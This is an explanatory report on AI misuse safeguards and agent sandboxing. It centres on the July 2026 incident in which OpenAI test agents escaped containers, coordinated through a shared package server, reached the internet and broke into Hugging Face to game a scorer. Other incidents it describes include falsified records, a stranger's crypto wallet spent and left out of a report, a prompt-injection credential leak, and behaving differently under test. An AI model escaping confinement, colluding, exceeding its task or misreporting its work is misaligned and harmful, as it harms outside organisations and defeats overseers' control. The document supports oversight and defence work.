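Distillation also weakens these safeguards. A developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions, then trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill. Companies use the same method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. The classifiers and account checks run on the original developer's servers, so a new model trained on the original's answers doesn't include them. If the new model's developer then releases its weights, anyone can use the transferred capabilities without those checks.

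It is hard to tell how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. Similar answers from two models can be a sign of distillation, but they can also come from similar training data.

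Companies can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, and they can check customers' identities. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the final answer alone. That protection can fail too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let reasoning move between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

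Refusing dangerous requests doesn't stop others from copying a model's dangerous skills. A student model can learn programming from thousands of harmless answers, and programming skill is much of what hacking requires. To prevent this, a company would have to refuse a large share of its ordinary business. It can realistically hope to make copying slower and more expensive, so that open models would also take longer to catch up.

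### The same knowledge for attack and defence

Schneier also doubts that anyone can build a model that defends well but can't attack. He compares the problem to medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work.

The companies reply partly that finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card described the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. This was a reasonable argument for broad access at the time, but Astra weakened it about ten weeks later. OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

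The stronger reply is that safeguards can allow a user to test their own network and refuse the same help against somebody else's, so they don't need to separate good knowledge from bad. Users then have to prove they own the network, which is easier for a large company than for a volunteer who maintains free software. Strict rules can therefore leave some defenders without help while well-equipped attackers use other models.

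### What this contributes against a takeover

Blocking misuse matters most for a takeover started by a person. Someone who wanted to release a hostile agent, or to use a model to seize computers for one, would have to defeat the safeguards or settle for a weaker open model. Either would take time, and an attempt to defeat the safeguards on a monitored service might attract attention before it succeeded.

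The same safeguards can stop some harmful actions that no user requested, because a classifier that blocks attack code does so whether or not a user asked for it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company ran retrospective tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI was judging its own system, but its conclusion suggests that misuse filters are worth running inside the company as well.

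Safeguards against misuse work only where someone has turned them on, so they don't cover stolen copies and often don't cover a company's own internal use. Misuse filters also screen for recognisable dangers, such as an exploit or instructions for a weapon. An AI system that gained power through work its owners had approved, such as managing servers or writing a company's software, might never produce anything these filters would block.

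## How AI agents are confined, and how that differs from limiting an employee

Confinement limits which files, machines and networks an agent's tools can reach, so an agent that makes a mistake or ignores its instructions can do less damage. Unlike a misuse filter, it doesn't depend on recognising harmful actions.

Companies usually confine an agent's tools rather than the model, whose weights stay on another server. An agent that escapes its sandbox may therefore reach private files or the internet without getting any closer to its own weights, unless it works inside the AI company on the systems that store or run them.

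### Five layers of confinement

The table runs roughly from the weakest layer to the strongest.

| Layer | What an agent inside can still reach | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions within a program | Anything the program can reach, once a rule or a user allows it | The program checks every action, and users read what they approve |
| Container | The files and connections placed inside, and the core of the host's operating system | That shared core has no flaw the agent can exploit |
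| Virtual machine | A simulated computer and any folders shared with it | The software running the simulation is sound, and the shared folders hold nothing too sensitive |
| Separate network | Other machines on the same network, and approved outside services | Engineers know every connection to other networks and have set it correctly |
| Physical separation | Everything inside the isolated site, including its staff | People check whatever enters or leaves |

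Permissions are the easiest layer of confinement to add. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The program that ran the agent also enforced these rules, so a flaw in the program could defeat them. Outsiders reported three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can write only to its project folder and has no network access by default.

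A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic uses containers for code that Claude runs in its chat product, with software called gVisor between the container and the kernel. Each container's files last only one session. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a test that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

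A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to escape, an agent that takes full control of that kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor, the program that runs the simulated computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders a user has shared. Anthropic first put the whole agent inside, but the product was then unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside. Customers' security teams also complained that the virtual machine's isolation kept their monitoring software from seeing inside it.

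Unlike the first three layers, network separation controls which other machines the agent can contact. A virtual machine with an open internet connection may confine an agent less than a container with no connection. Engineers also have to set up the separation correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cybersecurity tests in which testers told Claude it was in an offline simulation, but a mistake left it connected to the internet and it broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026 because of a zero-day rather than a setup mistake.

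Physical separation removes the network connection, but people still carry files and devices across the gap, as they did at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay co-written by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that a computer buried under metres of concrete would be safe but useless.

Anthropic found that its most dependable components were widely used ones, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, which had withstood skilled attackers for years. The part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself. This is a good reason to be wary of security software that a company builds in a hurry for its agents.

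### The openings a coding task needs

An online shop might ask an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent needs to read the shop's code, which may contain forgotten passwords. To test a fix, it has to run the code and probably install software packages that other people have published online. Installing them requires a network connection, and a malicious package can run its own commands.

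The agent may then search the web for an error message. A web page can contain a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions. To reproduce the double charge, the agent may need real order records and a database password that the whole team shares. If the agent uses that password, nobody can tell from the database's log whether the agent or a colleague made a change. Finally, the agent has to send its fix to the system that updates the website.

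The shop can narrow each of these openings. It can give the agent a private repository of checked packages, saved copies of manuals, made-up orders and a temporary password for one project, and it can have a colleague approve the release. This takes work to set up, and the agent will get stuck if the fault appears only with real orders. The quickest solution is then to give it the real database. Each exception may be sensible, but after enough of them the sandbox no longer keeps the agent away from much that matters.

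An attacker can steal data even through an approved connection. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so its network filter allowed that destination. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files through this service to an attacker's account. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that don't carry the credential it issued for that session.

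In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an authorised exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of those runs. Claude's training against prompt injection didn't help, because the instructions came from its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this, and that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

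Models resist injections from other sources much better. In one benchmark, single attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, the success rate was 5 to 6%. That is low for a chatbot that a few people try to trick, but an agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails a day gives attackers many more chances.

### How much access agents get

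Anthropic's experience suggests that companies are quickly giving agents more access. By spring 2026, its developers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, something the company says it would have immediately rejected a year earlier. Anthropic accepts that more access increases the damage a failure could do, but argues that failures have become less likely and that not using such capable agents would sacrifice too much.

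Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Anthropic's operating-system sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed inside the sandbox. The remaining requests should deserve more attention, but users may have lost the habit of reading them.

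Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. They seem to supervise it as a manager might, stepping in when something looks wrong. That requires them to notice the problem in time, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in teams. In Anthropic's "auto mode", software judges actions before they run and stops about 83% of those that go beyond the agent's task.

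These figures cover one company's staff and customers, and Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read the commands they approve. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* claims that smaller firms connect new models to every tool they can, but gives no count.

### Tests in weakened sandboxes

If agents have more access and people check them less, it matters more whether an agent stays inside its limits when it could leave. Anthropic tests this with Siren, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something that would help with the task, such as a password or a file, is just outside the sandbox, and nobody tells the agent that it may leave.

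Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the Siren test combines 26 weakened sandboxes with different tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Every model faces the same scenarios, without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The whole test runs inside a second, secure sandbox.

Siren counts an agent as reaching outside when it accesses or tries to access something beyond the boundary. It counts "misaligned use" only when the agent uses what it finds in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic ran a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios to measure how often models used credentials, files or other material from outside.

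| Model | Used outside material (separate test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | No figure | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The newest models still explored beyond the boundary in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. O'Rahilly told Wired that extra training against breaking rules could explain much of the improvement, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

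Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. Many of these agents seem to have gone too far because they took a broad instruction literally, which is less alarming than a wish to escape.

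Plain rules helped most. When the instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped, probably because it gave the agent something to do other than exploit the weakness or abandon the task. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six models had no misaligned use.

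Siren is good evidence that training and clear rules change how agents behave when a sandbox has a hole in it. It doesn't measure how often real sandboxes have holes, or whether an agent could break out of a sound one, so the 3.1% is not the chance that Mythos 5.2 will escape during an ordinary task. If a company ran a million tasks and 1 in 10,000 included a similar temptation, an agent with Mythos 5.2's rate would use outside material about three times, and one with Mythos 5's rate 39 times. The company would have to find out how common such temptations were.

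Some gaps in confinement are unintentional. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

An agent with a clean score may also still fail on rare occasions. One that misbehaves once in 1,000 tries has about an 18% chance of passing 1,700 independent tests in a row. Siren's scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes, so they aren't fully independent, and a clean score is somewhat weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

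A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If so, Siren may overstate the problem for current models. But a model that wanted to escape for its own purposes would have a reason to behave well in tests and wait for a real opportunity.

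### An agent compared with a dishonest employee

Employers have long had to give employees access they might abuse. An AI agent is easier to control than an employee in several ways. One is that software can record every command the agent runs and all the text it produces.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three of the company's four internet incidents, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company discovered the fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. No employer could replay its staff's work on this scale, but the January incident still went unnoticed in the records for about seven months.

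A developer can also put an agent in the same situation many times, which nobody can do with a job candidate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access. At that rate, a tester who ran the test only once would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

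A company can stop an agent almost immediately by ending its program and cancelling its credentials. Cowork gives each session its own limited credential, so the company can cut off the agent without locking out the user. But someone or something has to notice the problem first. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes how decoy credentials can help by revealing an intruder. Even then, stopping the agent doesn't recover data it has already sent elsewhere.

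AI agents are harder to oversee than employees mainly because of their speed and numbers. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a scenario from the forecast AI 2027 in which an AI company runs 200,000 expert programming agents at 30 times human speed, doing the work of about 6 million people. If the agents made one request for human approval per day for each person's worth of work, and a reviewer could handle 200 a day, the company would need 30,000 reviewers. The scenario may be wrong about the numbers or the date, but human checks become impractical at far smaller scales.

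Copies of a model also share its faults. When a bank hires a dishonest clerk, the other clerks are probably still honest. If training has given a model a tendency to misuse passwords, every copy has that tendency and may act on it in the same circumstances. This also helps defenders, because when they catch one copy they know to suspect all the others.

### Which human safeguards carry over

Least privilege applies well to AI agents and may work better for them than for employees, because an agent can request access for each small task and wait for a program to grant it. Redwood Research expects that cheap AI labour could make such fine-grained rules more affordable.

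Redwood also expects some pressure to isolate agents less than human researchers. Human researchers often work in separate computing environments so that they don't disrupt each other, which wastes some computing power but improves security. Agents might coordinate well enough to share machines, which would save that power but make it harder for the company to track what passes between them.

A company also has to decide whether agents may rewrite the software that enforces their own limits. Redwood considers it much safer to give them a researcher's permissions, which let them run experiments but not change the underlying systems. But it thinks agents with only those permissions could still poison training data or start a rogue deployment, since their ordinary work includes handling data and running models.

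Separating duties and requiring two-person approval can also work for AI agents, but only if the agents involved don't share the same weaknesses. Two copies of one model are likely to approve the same theft. Using a human or a different model as the second approver would reduce that risk, but different models may have learned similar faults from similar training data, and a human can't check very many requests.

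Vetting checks people for debts, convictions and foreign contacts, none of which a model has. The nearest equivalent for a model is a record of how its developer trained and tested it. This record can be far more detailed than a personnel file, but it is less useful for predicting behavior in a new situation, because people understand each other's motives better than they understand a model's.

Loyalty is harder to replace. Most employees don't look for ways around every rule, partly because they care about their colleagues or understand what the rule is for. Anthropic warns that more capable agents are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Siren's results suggest that training can make an agent stop at a boundary and report it, but nobody can yet confirm that the agent would do so when the stakes were much higher.

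The punishments that deter employees hardly apply to AI agents, which have no salary, reputation or freedom to lose. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but whether that prospect would deter it depends on what it wants, and a model that wanted badly enough to avoid retraining would have a reason to escape. The law can still punish the company that deployed the agent, and a large enough penalty gives the company a reason to confine it properly.

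## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach, and incidents like it

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got past several of these controls, one after another. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real organisation. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have each published an account, so outsiders can see far more clearly than in most breaches which defences failed.

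### From the first message to disclosure

The trouble began in May, during ordinary training runs unrelated to hacking. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents tasks that needed a file they couldn't get. The agents could download software from an internal package server so that they didn't have to contact the public internet. They started leaving notes on the server asking other agents for the missing files, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in the server to get online. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

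| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Exchanged messages through the package server, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around May 26 |
| June 26 to 27 | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders let the test continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, took the server offline on July 5, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on July 7 |
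| July 8 to 10 | Got online again, set up a new message board and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off |
| July 16 to 19 | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems on July 19 | Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, and an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests |
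| July 20 to 21 | Nothing further, since the tests had stopped | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, then disclosed this the next day |

OpenAI discovered its role in the breach partly by luck. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. This account comes from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

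### Why so many agents joined in

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 8. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

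If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents joined the board. That was enough because the others could use whatever one agent discovered. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for everyone. A company that estimates its risk from how often an agent misbehaves on its own would miss the effect of this sharing.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up.

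Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks had no honest solution. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought that helping the group was useful. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon joined it. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own task. Requiring one agent to approve another's actions would have been little use among agents like these.

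Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which an agent was rewarded for exploiting a flaw in its environment and copying a hidden answer. Such probing became more common over one of the internal model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained that model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. The July agents may therefore have learned to look for the same openings partly because of the security failure in May.

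### Which defences failed and which held

Isolation failed at more than one level. On July 9, two agents separately escaped their containers and took full control of the virtual machines underneath. On July 19, other agents escaped from a container on the package server by exploiting a recently published flaw in the operating system. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain". Containers are still an obstacle for most programs, but they were a weak barrier against a model that OpenAI was testing because it might be good at hacking.

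When one of the agents that controlled a virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package server, which could contact the outside world to fetch software. OpenAI had rebuilt this server on July 6, and the new version blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Agents got through less than two days later, and by July 9 they were using a previously unknown flaw.

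The agents also made contact with each other through the package server. OpenAI nominally had several layers of protection, but the agents could defeat two of them, the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet, by attacking that one machine.

Many workloads used the same login for that server, so agents could read and write each other's messages without breaking into anything. OpenAI removed the shared login after the July 5 discovery, but the agents found another way to leave messages, using only the permission to install software. Removing the login had closed one route without fixing the underlying problem, which was that supposedly isolated agents shared a server.

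Hugging Face had a credentials problem too. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own report, a setup mistake had given one shared account administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of linked servers. One stolen credential then gave access to all of them. Least privilege worked in another part of the system, where an agent with the credentials for a single server could read information about that server but was refused when it asked for more.

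*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from SANS ISC, a centre that tracks internet threats, argues that the lessons are old ones, such as isolating code and using credentials that expire quickly. This is right about most of the technical failures, but doesn't explain why OpenAI let the test continue after noticing something wrong.

OpenAI's alerts worked several times. The June 27 alert came 14 days before the breach. The July 5 alert followed an outage that the agents caused by overloading the server, so agents that did not cause an outage might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI reports no further alert until July 19, although agents posted an average of about 14,000 messages and files a day between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. The July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

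The most damaging failure was in triage, where people decide which alerts matter. On June 27, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other systems, but they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. They may have thought the activity was normal, because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking.

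On July 5 they found that the agents had administrator control, and they quickly repaired the server and reported the flaw to its maker. But testing resumed two days later with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board, which another OpenAI team had seen in May, mattered.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report leaves out almost all the reasoning of both the models and the staff. The objection is fair, because without that reasoning outsiders can't tell whether the responders lacked information, authority or a clear rule, and each of these would need a different remedy.

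### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with detecting the intrusion from a combination of signals. But the detection came late. According to noze, several tools had produced warnings during the attack, and nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time.

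The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. That is fast by ordinary standards, since intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several clusters.

Even so, the damage was limited. Hugging Face later reported, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. They also took credentials and four private collections of the company's source code. They had permission to change some of that code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its published software. The agents' narrow aim may have helped as much as the defences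 did, since an attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could have done more damage with the same access.

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, too many to examine by hand. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse them, safeguards meant to stop attackers from misusing the models blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days.

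### OpenAI's changes and its new alarm

OpenAI made its most drastic changes only after linking the breach to its agents. On July 20 it began removing the package server from the test environment, blocked outbound traffic and required stronger virtual machines. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. It has since made plans to add two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, set up decoys that reveal intruders, and have AI agents regularly attack its own systems.

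OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It had previously concentrated this monitoring on staff who used models for programming, which left much of its research work with less coverage. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

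The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it with hindsight from this case. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI already had one two weeks before the breach.

The new response rules may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A day's warning would leave plenty of time for this.

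Someone still has to decide what counts as a false alarm. The June responders had an accurate explanation for the activity, and future responders might accept the same explanation if the rule is loosely written. OpenAI is preparing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board. On November 9 it also used its *Safety* news page to announce Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads.

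### Were the conditions too unusual to matter?

OpenAI had removed many safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents had no filters against hacking and lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain agents in OpenAI's products. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attempt something similar.

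The breach is still a fair test of confinement, because OpenAI had weakened the restraints on the models but not the sandbox, which was supposed to compensate for the weaker restraints. The ordinary filters would not have solved the problem, because they would have blocked the hacking test itself. And the first messages and escapes happened during ordinary training in May.

OpenAI's evidence that its products are safer is encouraging but preliminary. In new experiments, adding a product's usual software and instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Those seven might have been enough to break in, since a few agents made the key discoveries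 in July, but they would have made far fewer attempts and had less help.

Physically separating the test network from the internet would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. The agents had no way to carry data across an air gap themselves, and a test like ExploitGym has no paying customers who need a connection. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software onto a disconnected network in advance. This would have taken more time and reduced flexibility, but the critics who favour air gaps seem to be right here.

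An air gap would not have stopped the agents from cooperating or from attacking OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, before anyone stopped them, agents took control of a cluster and read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from an OpenAI store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report does not describe any theft of model weights, but the same access would still be a serious breach on a disconnected network that also held weights.

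OpenAI has since moved towards isolating its most advanced models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes offline environments for training and testing them. OpenAI set its strongest models to attack these environments, and the reported findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding such holes in a deliberate exercise is much better than learning of them from a victim's disclosure. But the findings also suggest that an environment designed to be offline can still have connections its builders don't know about.

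### What the outside investigators could see

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Each record was extremely long, so they relied on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They also say that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

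About 7% of the evaluated records contained small falsifications by the agents, which were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. A record of an agent's actions is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it.

OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. Their investigation did not cover the May incidents during training, the July 19 attack on OpenAI, or the company's response and planned fixes. It therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but it can't show why OpenAI's staff let the test continue or whether the new monitoring would have worked.

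OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

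Hugging Face's own reconstruction agrees with OpenAI's account on the main events. This is a useful check, since Hugging Face had good reason to look for damage that OpenAI might prefer to play down.

### Who answers for the damage

Hugging Face had to investigate and rebuild its systems because of a test it had no part in. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report in August.

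Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while OpenAI's staff had tried to contain the agents. A prosecutor might struggle to show that any person intended the break-in. If so, a company could face less legal risk for failing to contain a hacking agent than a person would for releasing one deliberately.

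### Other incidents in 2026

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still calls the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident of its kind involving its models. By late September the company had notified dozens of outside organisations of incidents involving its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, but others had only posted unwanted material on websites, so not every organisation notified had been broken into.

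In October OpenAI added four cases to its public list, all from June, and rated two critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical and continued anyway. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which could have rewarded the behaviour. In the other critical case, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

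A third agent lacked the money for a programming task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left the payment out of its report, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*.

Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause, the setup mistake that left supposedly offline tests connected to the internet. The agents did not need a zero-day to reach the internet, and those that believed they were in a simulation had less reason to hold back. OpenAI's agents often knew they were exceeding their task. Clearer instructions and correct settings might have prevented most of Anthropic's cases, but they would not have been enough for OpenAI's.

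OpenAI's list had 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later. In the latest, on October 6, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI disclosed that incident within ten days, which may mean the new monitoring works. It is too early to conclude that incidents have become rarer, because any October incident that takes four months to find won't appear until February.

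## Detecting and stopping agents that act without permission

OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach but let the test continue, so the alert made no difference. An alert comes early in incident response, the work of finding, stopping and cleaning up after a breach. Someone still has to work out what the alert means, stop every agent involved and look for damage, and the agents may keep working in the meantime.

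### From the first log entry to the clean-up

Suppose an agent at an AI company starts extra copies of itself without permission. To notice this, the company needs a log of the commands its agents run, the accounts they use and the machines they contact. Software can write each entry almost instantly. The usual problem is that some machines keep poor logs or send them to a team that doesn't know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

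Other software then scans the log and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews an agent's work afterwards from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes. Like the account reviews that catch misuse, a later review can cover a long series of actions, but it happens after any harm has been done.

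According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review. Human review is often slow. The alert may wait behind many false alarms, especially at night or on a weekend. The reviewer may then have to read a very long record and find the employee who started the agent to ask whether they approved the copies.

If the alarm seems real, someone must decide how much to stop. Pausing one agent costs little, but halting a training run can waste a lot of expensive computing time, so the person on duty may want a manager's approval first.

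AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised actions against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its work around the end of September. AISI tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. A government institute can pause its work more easily than a company with customers and competitors can.

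Once somebody decides to stop the agent, the company can cancel its credentials. This is quick unless staff or other programs use the same ones, in which case people may hesitate because cancelling them would interrupt that work too. The responders also have to find any other credentials the agent has collected.

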